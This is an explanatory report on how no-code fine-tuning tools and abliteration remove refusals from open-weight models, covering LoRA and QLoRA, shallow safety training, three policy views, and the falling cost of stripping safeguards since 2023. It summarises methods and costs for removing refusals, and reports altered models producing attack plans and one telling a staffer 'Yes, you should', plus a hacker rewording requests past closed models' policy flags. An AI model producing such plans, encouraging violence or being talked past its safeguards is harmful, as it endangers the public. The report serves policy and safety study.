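# No-code fine-tuning tools and the removal of safeguards from open AI models

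## How open models are made safe and how they can be changed

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Developers usually give such a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. But anyone who downloads the model can also change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this can change what it refuses. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. This used to take programming skill and a lot of expensive hardware. Free programs now do it through menus and buttons, and compression lets some of them run on a single graphics card in a home computer. People use these programs to train models that sort news stories or read bank documents. They can also use them to produce an altered model, meaning a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed or weakened.

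### Weights, and what releasing them means

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, a computer converts the text so far into numbers and multiplies them by a long series of matrices, which are tables of numbers called weights. The software is much the same from one model to the next, so the weights contain nearly everything particular to a model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of these two open-weight models has 20.9 billion weights in a 12.8-gibibyte file, and the larger took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train. Anyone who downloads the larger model can build on it without repeating that training.

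A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and customers send their requests there. The company can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases to show what control a developer loses when the weights are public. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Deleting the official copy would make the model harder to find, but copies already downloaded would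 still work. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that after release it has no way "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

Monitoring fails for the same reason, because a model on a private computer doesn't have to send a record of its use to anyone. A developer can publish a separate filter with the weights, but users can choose not to run it, leaving only the protection inside the weights. This lack of central control is also the main attraction of open models. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier.

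### How safety training produces refusals

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns language, facts and skills by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to refuse requests. Post-training, which includes safety training, then turns the base model into an assistant. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method as a mixture of example answers for the model to imitate and preference training, which makes better-rated answers more likely and worse-rated ones less likely. For a harmful request, the better-rated answer is a refusal.

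Refusal is a narrower concept than "safe behaviour". *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) counts a response as a refusal if it clearly declines the request or redirects the user to general safety advice without fulfilling it. Any attempt to comply, even a partial one, counts as a non-refusal. A refusal rate therefore reflects how often a model tries to comply, and a model that never refuses may still give useless or wrong answers.

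Qi and colleagues found that safety training often changes little beyond how a reply begins. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B (a 2023 model from Meta with about 7 billion weights) opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. Text that starts as an apology usually continues as one, and the base model had already learned that pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore score well by making a few opening words likely, and little in the process pushes it to change how the model would continue after them.

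Newer training methods suppress harmful text further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged method with standard preference training on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed harmful text at each position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 on the paper's scale with standard training and 9.0 with the staged method. Shallow refusals are thus a product of particular training methods, which developers can improve. However, the paper measured these models before anyone else had changed their weights.

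### Why the knowledge stays

If safety training mostly changes how a reply opens, the model may still have the knowledge needed for the answers it withholds. A broader version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to answer in. As stated, the hypothesis is too vague to test, because it doesn't define what counts as knowledge or how much change is superficial.

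Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make it measurable. They ask how long the shortest program is that gets a model to perform a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. The program may contain training examples, extra weights or a prompt, all of which count towards its length. If a very short program suffices, the model must already have contained most of what the task needs. The true minimum length cannot be computed, so the experiments give upper bounds. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes, about the size of a small image, was enough for strong performance. Pretrained models could also reach high scores, but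 often needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that length by several orders of magnitude, making abilities already learned in pretraining much easier to reach.

The tasks in that study were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so applying the result to refusals is an extrapolation. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied refusals more directly in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They found that a simple statistical readout of a model's internal activity recovered much of the information the model declined to state. A readout fitted to the base model sometimes worked on the safety-trained version as well, though it carried over poorly for political figures and invented names. The evidence is limited because the models had 9 billion weights or fewer and the questions concerned contested social statistics, such as the average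 IQ of a country, which are very different from laboratory technique.

Critics of the general hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising as post-training data grows, which would be unexpected if post-training only adjusted the format. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that in some models, including Gemma 3, the information available at the point where the model gives its answer declined after post-training. The hypothesis therefore held for the model's internal representation of the text but failed for the model as a whole. Post-training probably changes more than the format. The evidence better supports the narrower claim about refusals, that the training suppresses an answer and mostly does not erase the knowledge it would draw on.

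### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning uses the same method as safety training, but people other than the model's developer can do it. The software takes an example, calculates how probable the current weights make the desired answer, and works out whether to raise or lower each weight to make that answer more probable. These directions are called gradients. The software then adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process with more examples. The weights that produce refusals are not locked, so fine-tuning can change them too.

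Changing every weight in a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition, now commonly called an adapter. For each matrix $W$ that they wanted to change, they used

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ stays frozen and only $B$ and $A$ learn. Suppose $W$ has 4096 rows and 4096 columns. That makes 16,777,216 numbers, or about 16.8 million. Let $B$ have 4096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ 16 rows and 4096 columns. Multiplied together they give another 4096 by 4096 matrix, which can be added to $W$ entry by entry. But $B$ holds only 65,536 numbers and so does $A$, for a total of 131,072. That is 0.78% of the original.

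The adapter can make only certain changes, because every row of $BA$ is a mixture of the same 16 rows of $A$. This number, 16, is the adapter's rank. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change of this sort. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, even though the full matrices had a rank as high as 12,288.

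Adapters are also easy to share. For GPT-3, storing one adaptation took 35 megabytes instead of 350 gigabytes. A user can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or compute $W + BA$ once and save the result, which runs as fast as the original model. An alteration can therefore be shared as a small add-on or as a complete model.

### Quantization and memory

Memory is the other obstacle. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same model takes 4 gigabytes. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists similar sizes for Llama 3 8B, which has 8.03 billion weights and takes 16.06 GB in 16-bit form and 4.02 GB in 4-bit form.

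Four bits can represent only 16 values, so 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. To limit the rounding error, the software splits the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale, so that an unusually large weight makes the rounding less accurate only within its own block. Storing one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 8-billion-weight model to 4.5 GB unless the scales are also compressed. Developers now release models already quantized. OpenAI released gpt-oss with most of its weights at 4.25 bits, so that the smaller model runs in 16 GB of memory.

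Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Running it requires memory for the weights and some working space. Training all of its weights also requires memory for a gradient for every weight and for the optimizer's records, which are running averages of past gradients used to calculate the next update. In *LlamaFactory*, the paper behind a popular fine-tuning program, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put the total at 18 bytes per weight for ordinary mixed-precision training. A model with 8 billion weights would therefore need 144 GB, nine times as much as its 16-bit weights alone. Adapters remove most of the extra memory because frozen weights need no stored gradients or optimizer records. Most of the remaining memory holds the frozen model itself, which quantization can shrink.

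Combining the two was difficult because earlier quantized models could run but broke down in training. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, solved this by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits, expanding them to 16 bits for each calculation, and training only a 16-bit adapter. This cut the graphics memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion weights from more than 780 GB to less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional card. Their 33-billion-weight model trained on a single consumer card in under 12 hours. The paper reported that this model reached 97.8% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot benchmark, but warned that such benchmarks were not trustworthy.

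For a model of about 7 billion weights, Zheng and colleagues measured the memory each method used, and the program's own page, LLaMA Factory, gives rougher estimates:

| Method | Measured, Zheng and colleagues | Estimated, LLaMA Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 38.7 GB | 60 to 120 GB |
| Training an adapter on a 16-bit model | 16.3 GB | 16 GB |
| Training an adapter on a 4-bit model | 7.5 GB | 6 GB |

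The figures for full training vary most because they depend on how precisely the software stores the extra numbers. An ordinary gaming card can meet the requirement in the bottom row.

### No-code tools

No-code tools let users fine-tune or edit a model through menus and buttons, without programming. One of the older ones is LlamaFactory, from researchers at Beihang University and Peking University. According to its changelog, it added a web interface in July 2023, weeks after QLoRA appeared. Users can look over a dataset, accept defaults for most settings, start training and follow its progress on a chart. According to the 2024 paper, LlamaFactory supported over 100 models, and people had used it to build hundreds of published models.

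LLaMA Factory promotes mundane examples of its use: information extraction from bank documents, news classification, a personal tour guide, medical diagnosis and role-play. Because the project chose these examples itself, they are evidence of what the tool is for, but not of how often people use it for anything else.

Unsloth, which already made fine-tuning software for programmers, launched the newer Unsloth Studio as a beta in March 2026 (Unsloth, 2026). Studio trains, runs and exports models in one place and supports more than 500 of them. It can also build a training set from ordinary PDFs, spreadsheets and Word files, which users would otherwise have to do themselves. By November 2026 it also had a desktop app for Windows, Mac and Linux. Unsloth advertises training at twice the speed with 70% less memory. It also states that Studio can work entirely offline and that the company collects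 no usage telemetry. This would suit a clinic with confidential records, but it also leaves Unsloth with no routine way to see what people train.

Both are general tools. The software runs the same operation whether the training examples teach a model the layout of an invoice or teach it to stop refusing requests.

### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

People say that someone has "jailbroken" or "uncensored" an open model when they may mean quite different events.

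People sometimes remove a model's refusals on purpose. They can do this by fine-tuning, which has become cheap, or by abliteration, which edits the model's weights directly, without further training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues note that this can happen even when the training data is harmless, so someone who only wanted a tour guide chatbot may unknowingly end up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

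Removing refusals exposes what a model already contains, but adding an ability that pretraining never supplied requires new training data. The OpenAI model card also distinguishes attackers who bypass refusals from those who directly optimize a model for harm. Adding knowledge is probably harder than removing refusals. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which forcing new facts into a model during fine-tuning made it less consistent and more likely to invent things.

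Counting refusals can show that a model's safeguards were deliberately removed or accidentally lost, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. A model could gain a dangerous skill and still refuse most requests, or stop refusing altogether and still lack dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's pretraining data to try to leave the model with less dangerous knowledge to reveal if its refusals were removed. How well this worked is disputed, and Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found the filtering ineffective.

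## Three views of what easier tools change

People who agree that open-weight models have become easy to alter still disagree about whether this matters. Some think easier tools let many more people misuse models. Others think the tools add little to what people could already do, or that everyone should have them even if they add more. A third group thinks the debate should not focus on tools, because lasting protection has to come from the model itself or from the decision whether to release it.

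Much of the public argument is about programs that only remove refusals. Objections to those programs don't necessarily apply to general training tools such as LlamaFactory and Unsloth Studio.

### Easier tools let many more people misuse models

Noam Schwartz is chief executive of Alice, a company that tests AI models for their developers and sells AI security. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report carried by WYSU, he said that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, but that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago's business school, makes a similar point in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times investigation reprinted by The Irish Times. He said the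 work once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

Put as an argument, the view is this:

1. Some people would use an AI model to do harm but lack the skill, money or patience to remove its refusals.
2. Easier tools take away that obstacle, and anyone who uses them can pass the result to people who only have to download it.
3. An altered model gives these people what an ordinary chatbot withholds, including plans and encouragement, and its developer can't see what they ask.
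4. Some of them will act on what they get.

If all four hold, easier tools add to harm even if skilled criminals gain nothing from them.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the first premise. According to the NPR report, Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum asking how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommending a refusal-removal program. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. Neither case shows how many such people there are or whether the model's help was any good.

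In April 2026 the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, gave members of the House of Representatives a closed-door demonstration of altered models. Nickel (2026) reported in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* that NCITE had asked an ordinary model and an altered one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, and the altered one gave step-by-step instructions. Members also typed in their own questions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. Andy Ogles, who chairs its cyber subcommittee, was struck by how easy the models were to obtain, which he said "increases the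 probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this".

The test was good evidence that altered models comply with requests, but much weaker evidence that their answers are useful. Nickel's account mentions no check of whether the answers were correct, or better than what someone could find in an hour with a search engine. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the test. One congressman said afterwards that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. That may well be true, but making a weapon takes much more than a fluent answer to that question.

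NCITE's second concern doesn't depend on the quality of the instructions. Samuel Hunter, its senior scientist, told NPR that he worried more about altered models egging users on, and described the "bubbly persona" some of them adopt in response to a plan to build a bomb. He asked listeners to imagine a person with no other social connections talking to one. NCITE returned to Congress in September with a demonstration for the whole House. NCITE (2026) reports that a congressional staffer obtained a plan for a terrorist attack from an altered model and then asked whether to go through with it. The model answered, "Yes, you should." Someone who found the same instructions in a library wouldn't get that encouragement. But ordinary chatbots sometimes do this too, which is a difficulty for Hunter's argument. The NPR report notes that people have planned mass violence with chatbots whose safeguards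 were in place, and that some parents accuse such chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, is more concerned about who can get an altered model than about who can make one. He accepts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering altered models to everyone without restriction. He calls Hugging Face, which hosts thousands of these models, "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single alteration can give many users a compromised model.

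Woodward's distinction strengthens the case against hosts but complicates the case against tools. If one competent person can supply everybody, it matters less whether a thousand others can do the same. Easier tools would then mostly add speed and variety, though speed could still matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free refusal-removal program, told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

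Hardware also limits Schwartz's claim. A $400 laptop can run a small model, but the largest open models need far more computing power. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to account for most misuse of frontier-size models. Companies can remove this barrier by running a large model themselves and selling access to it. Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, reports that one such company, Abliteration, launched a cheaper "unrestricted" model in October 2026. Its customers don't need a powerful computer or the skill to change a model's weights.

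Several of the companies that give these warnings have something to gain from them. Alice, which calls altered chatbots "the perfect accomplice" for crime, sells protection against that threat. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that state and non-state actors would probably use models like the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 to cause real harm, and it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Their tests may still be sound, but more tests from people with nothing to sell would help. Schwartz said people could use altered models "for great things and terrible things", and told the Financial Times that society should prepare.

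### The tools add little harm

A common reply is that an altered model may produce alarming text without making anyone more dangerous. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) set out a procedure for judging open models by their marginal risk. Most of its 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face, which release or host open models and software.

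The procedure has six steps. First, the analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Second and third, the analyst establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and what already defends against it. Fourth, the analyst asks what open models add. Fifth, the analyst asks how easily defenders could adapt, since the same models may help them too. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

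Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Several showed that a model could produce something harmful but did not examine whether people could get it elsewhere. A model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so did public websites. They noted that an incomplete study could still be right about the danger, but was insufficient evidence that open models had increased it.

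Applied to tools, the argument becomes:

1. Harm counts against a tool only if it would not have happened without the tool.
2. People who want to do harm already have search engines, ordinary software and closed chatbots that they can talk into helping.
3. For most kinds of misuse, nobody has shown that altered models add much to these, and many defences work regardless of how the attacker prepared.

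On this reasoning easier tools add little harm as far as anyone knows, and restricting them would sacrifice their benefits for almost nothing.

A hacking case from 2026 supports the second premise. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest ability who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. Together, the models flagged ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he reworded the request and continued. If a model with safeguards will help an attacker this much, removing the safeguards from another model adds less than it first appears to.

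Uren himself, however, concludes that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle", so governments should spend their effort on securing computer systems. He thinks open models already speed up hacking for expert users and will get better at it. His conclusion could be true even if easier tools added a great deal of harm.

Marginal risk, the harm a model would add to that of existing technology, has become the usual standard for judging open releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in its favour, and OpenAI used a version of it before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than before because it would be unable to intervene effectively after release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with closed models and with the open models DeepSeek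 R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

Results under this standard depend on the baseline. If each developer compares its model with those already available, every release can look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps rising. The same goes for tools, since each new program may be only slightly easier to use than the one before. Kapoor and colleagues asked what happens when a developer releases a model's weights. The argument about tools starts from that release and concerns how much a no-code tool adds for people who could otherwise have used a programmer's script or downloaded someone else's altered copy. A finding that releasing weights adds little risk would suggest that the tools also add little, but a finding that it adds a lot would not show whether the tools do.

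Assessments of marginal risk can also go out of date quickly. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples in full, one of which was the automated search for software vulnerabilities. They judged the added risk low because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded in using open models this way. One of their stated assumptions was that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By September 2026 that assumption looked much less safe. Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3, in Anthropic's tests, developed exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Defenders have stronger models as well, so the added risk might still be low, but the 2024 assessment doesn't establish that.

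Their other example was fake sexual images of real people, where they found that open models had done clear harm. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but with open image models, someone with skill could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill could then use it. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of the general models but "feasible and warranted" to crack down on the distribution of versions made for this purpose. Text models may not follow the same pattern, but this is the route to harm that worries Woodward, and it counted as a real addition to risk under the framework most often cited in defence of openness.

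A lack of proof that the harm is large also doesn't show that it is small. Casper and colleagues, who want much stronger safeguards for open models, concede that it is unclear how much risk such models add compared with closed ones. People who think new technology should be free until proven harmful will see that uncertainty as a reason not to restrict it, while those worried about bioweapons may not want to wait for proof before acting.

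### People should be free to use unrestricted models

Weidmann's defence of his program doesn't depend on how much harm it adds. He told NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system like a search engine, and that criminals use it as they use other tools. He calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". He objects above all to a very small set of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he says creates "a stifling intellectual climate".

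His case can be set out like this:

1. A language model is a tool for finding and processing information, and responsibility for its use lies with the user.
2. A refusal is a company's decision about what other people may ask.
3. Governments and large companies will have unrestricted models whatever the public is allowed.
4. If only they have them, AI will lock in their power.

On this view, everyone should be able to remove refusals from open models, and the tools for doing it should stay free. Weidmann is working to keep his program available in case hosts such as Hugging Face take down altered models.

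Kapoor and colleagues argue for a milder version of the second premise. The first benefit of open models they list is that these models spread power over "acceptable model behavior." People increasingly get information and talk to one another through AI, much as they do through social media, and the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and won't do. With an open model, other developers can choose differently. They leave room for limits on particular uses, as their treatment of fake sexual images shows, whereas Weidmann defends removing refusals in general.

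Hunter's point about encouragement is a problem for the comparison with search engines. A search engine returns pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes a plan for the person asking, answers follow-up questions and may praise the idea. Weidmann's first premise is also in some tension with his fourth. If a model is only a kind of search engine, it is hard to see why exclusive access to an unrestricted model would lock in power "forever". He could fairly answer that control of information has always been a source of power, but the more power he attributes to models, the more it matters who else gets them.

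People who defend altered models also point to practical benefits, of which security research has the most support. Testing a system's defences involves asking for what an attacker would ask for, and ordinary models often refuse. Abliteration says its model will take on jobs that others turn down, such as simulated attacks on computer systems and tests of AI agents. The company is advertising a product, and Wright notes that TechCrunch got its AI to write password-stealing code and to help with cultivating a dangerous pathogen. But GitHub, which hosts software, accepts the general point. It bans material that directly supports active attacks but allows code that people could use to develop malware, because of its value to education and security research. Schwartz also counts cybersecurity research and catching criminals among the legitimate uses.

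Hunter suggests that law enforcement might use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Kapoor and colleagues cite an academic project that needed models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech. Wright complains that the leading models often mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones.

Privacy is a weaker argument for removing refusals than it is for open models. An open model running on a hospital's own computers is just as private with its refusals intact. Privacy matters mainly to someone whose request a closed model would refuse or report. That could be a security researcher with a confidential client or the sort of person NCITE worries about, whose prompts it describes as untraceable.

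General no-code tools have broader benefits, most of them unrelated to refusals. Tse and colleagues mention adapting models to languages and professions that large developers neglect. Restricting all fine-tuning tools would put those uses at risk, but restricting only refusal-removal programs would not.

### Protection belongs in the model or the release decision

Casper and colleagues focus on what developers can do. Their paper describes 16 open technical problems in making open-weight models safer, at different stages of a model's life. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model so that its safeguards are harder to undo. Before release, they can alter the model as an attacker would and measure what it can then do. They can also give a limited group access first, watch for unexpected uses, and change their plans while they still can. After release,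 researchers can trace where altered copies have gone.

Makers of fine-tuning software barely figure in this scheme, and a good argument for leaving them out goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can change them. If one toolmaker refuses to help, another program will do the job.
2. The maker of training software usually can't tell a harmful use from a harmless one.
3. The developer decides what a model learns, how hard its safeguards are to remove and whether the public gets the weights. After release nobody controls all the copies.
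4. Protection in the model, unlike protection in a tool, goes wherever the model goes.

Effort should therefore go into building the model and deciding whether to release it, and toolmakers are the wrong target. Casper and colleagues don't go that far. They limit their paper to technical safeguards and say this is not a judgement on the importance of governance or other measures. Four of them also worked on the marginal-risk framework, so the two groups are not rival camps.

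The argument is strongest on the decision to release a model. Since developers lose control of a model when they release its weights, Tse and colleagues want them to set more cautious limits for an open release than for a closed service. Large companies say they already work this way. Google told the Financial Times that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

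All of this relies on competing companies restraining themselves. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026. Two months earlier, its GLM-5.3 model had complied with every harmful request in one set of tests by Anthropic, which had first removed the model's safeguards. Better practice at Z.AI would help only with its next model.

Protection inside the model is less certain. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work best for removing whole areas of science and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. It may be hardest to apply to hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Ethayarajh adds that a model never trained on dangerous material might be too "naive" to notice malicious use.

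Casper and colleagues also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They say the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". That aim makes it harder to leave toolmakers out, because how onerous the work is depends on the software as well as the model. If a developer makes a safeguard ten times as laborious to remove and someone then writes a program that automates the work, the developer has gained little. But a safeguard that only a great deal of data and computing power could defeat would hold up fairly well, however convenient the tools became.

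Weidmann has little reason to welcome this defence of toolmakers, because developers who filter the training data or withhold the weights restrict the public more thoroughly than any rule about software could. A program that removes refusals can't give users knowledge that the model never had.

Andrew Arditi doesn't fit any of these positions exactly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and traced their refusals to one simple feature of their internal activity. Other people built abliteration on that finding. When Stokel-Walker asked him about altered models on Hugging Face, Arditi said, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Research into how refusals work can help developers improve them, but this paper also made them easier to remove. His case complicates the question of who is responsible, because anyone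 who extends responsibility from the user to the toolmaker has to explain why it doesn't also extend to the researcher.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about facts. Schwartz's argument holds only if many people who could not previously remove a model's refusals can now do so, and would use the result to do harm. If most users of altered models simply download them, how many people can make one matters much less, and the focus shifts from toolmakers to hosts, as Woodward suggests. The marginal-risk argument depends on what an altered model provides beyond a search engine or a closed chatbot, which may differ for a phishing email, a cyberattack and a biological weapon. The case for protecting the model itself depends on whether developers can make alteration hard enough to deter people, and whether that protection would withstand better tools.

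Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People differ on who should have to prove their case while the evidence is incomplete, those who want to restrict a tool or those who want to distribute it. They also differ on who should decide what a model refuses, and whether a company's good reasons for a refusal give it any claim over a copy on someone else's computer. And they disagree about what responsibility people bear for harm that others do with their work, and whether it matters that a program only removes refusals.

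## How much skill and money it takes to remove refusals

Schwartz's remark about the $400 laptop is a claim about both money and skill. Money was never much of an obstacle. In 2023 researchers removed the refusals from a leading open model for less than $200. Removing refusals takes much less skill now than it did then, but it is less clear how much of that is due to menus and buttons. The best-known program for removing refusals has neither, and its users type two lines of text.

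### The stages of the work

To make an altered model by fine-tuning, someone has to get a model, get suitable training data, train, check the result and run it. No-code tools such as LlamaFactory and Unsloth Studio help with some of these stages much more than others:

| Stage | What a specialist had to know in 2023 | What a no-code tool does now | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a model | Where to find the weights and which software could read them | Lists models and downloads the chosen one | Picking a model that is good enough and fits the computer |
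| Getting data | How to write or collect examples and format them | Formats examples and can build them from documents | Deciding what the examples should teach, and whether they are any good |
| Training | How to write a script, choose settings and fix crashes | Supplies the script and default settings, and charts progress | Finding the hardware and noticing when training has gone wrong |
| Checking | How to test both refusals and general ability | Opens a chat window for trying the model | Judging whether the answers are right |
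| Running | How to compress the model and load it | Exports the model and runs it | Having enough memory |

Training used to require the most specialised knowledge, much of it for the tedious work of getting several pieces of software to run together on one graphics card. No-code tools now do nearly all of that work.

No-code tools help far less with data than with training. Unsloth Studio can turn a folder of PDFs into training examples, but removing refusals by fine-tuning takes examples of a model complying with harmful requests, which few people have. *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023) itemised the costs for two closed models. Producing the examples cost about $180, mostly to have undergraduate research assistants write the requests. The training cost $2.10 for GPT-3.5 and an estimated $63 for GPT-4. Data therefore made up about 99% of the total for GPT-3.5 and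 three-quarters for GPT-4, so software that made only the training easier would have saved little.

Later methods need less data. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned away the refusals of models from two families with 51 examples. Abliteration doesn't need example answers. According to Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, a paper from Schwartz's company Alice, it takes "no labeled data, no GPU cluster, and minimal expertise". Removing the need for a dataset is probably the biggest change for beginners.

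Checking an altered model well is still hard, because a model that has stopped refusing may give useless answers. For *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) had a person read all 886 of their altered model's answers on one benchmark, and ran two tests of general ability to see whether the model had got worse. Dombrowski and colleagues have since packaged such tests with the removal methods, but for researchers who can run code. A beginner can see whether a model still refuses by asking it a question it used to refuse, but judging whether the answer is correct takes knowledge of the subject. People who need a chatbot to tell them how to make a weapon usually lack that knowledge.

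### What it has cost since 2023

The lowest recorded price for a paid removal, less than $0.20, is also one of the earliest. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on 10 examples. The model was closed, so OpenAI did the training on its own servers and could screen what customers uploaded. The service gave customers one setting to adjust, and anyone with an account and the right 10 examples could have done the same without owning a graphics card or knowing much about training.

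Lermen and colleagues needed to know about model training. They spent less than $200 on producing data and renting one graphics processor. Afterward, Llama 2-Chat 70B refused 5 of 783 harmful requests, down from 744. They chose not to publish the dataset or their exact methods, so anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to recreate part of it.

In *Badllama 3*, a July paper from the research group Palisade Research, Volkov (2024) reduced the training cost to under $2.50 for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights and under $0.50 for one with 8 billion. The smaller model could also be trained in half an hour on a free Google service. These prices exclude the cost of the data, which Volkov reused from earlier Palisade projects. Lermen and colleagues' $200 includes it, so the real fall in cost was smaller than the one from $200 to $2.50.

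These older figures are still cited. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in October 2026, gives the $200 as the price of computing alone, although that sum also paid for data.

The 2026 figures are in minutes, and most come from people with a product to sell or promote. Orr reports altering six models, with 8 to 30 billion weights, in under an hour on "a single consumer machine". This is a vendor's figure, and Orr doesn't describe the machine and warns that larger models might behave differently. Weidmann, who made the tool, reports 90 minutes for Gemma 4.

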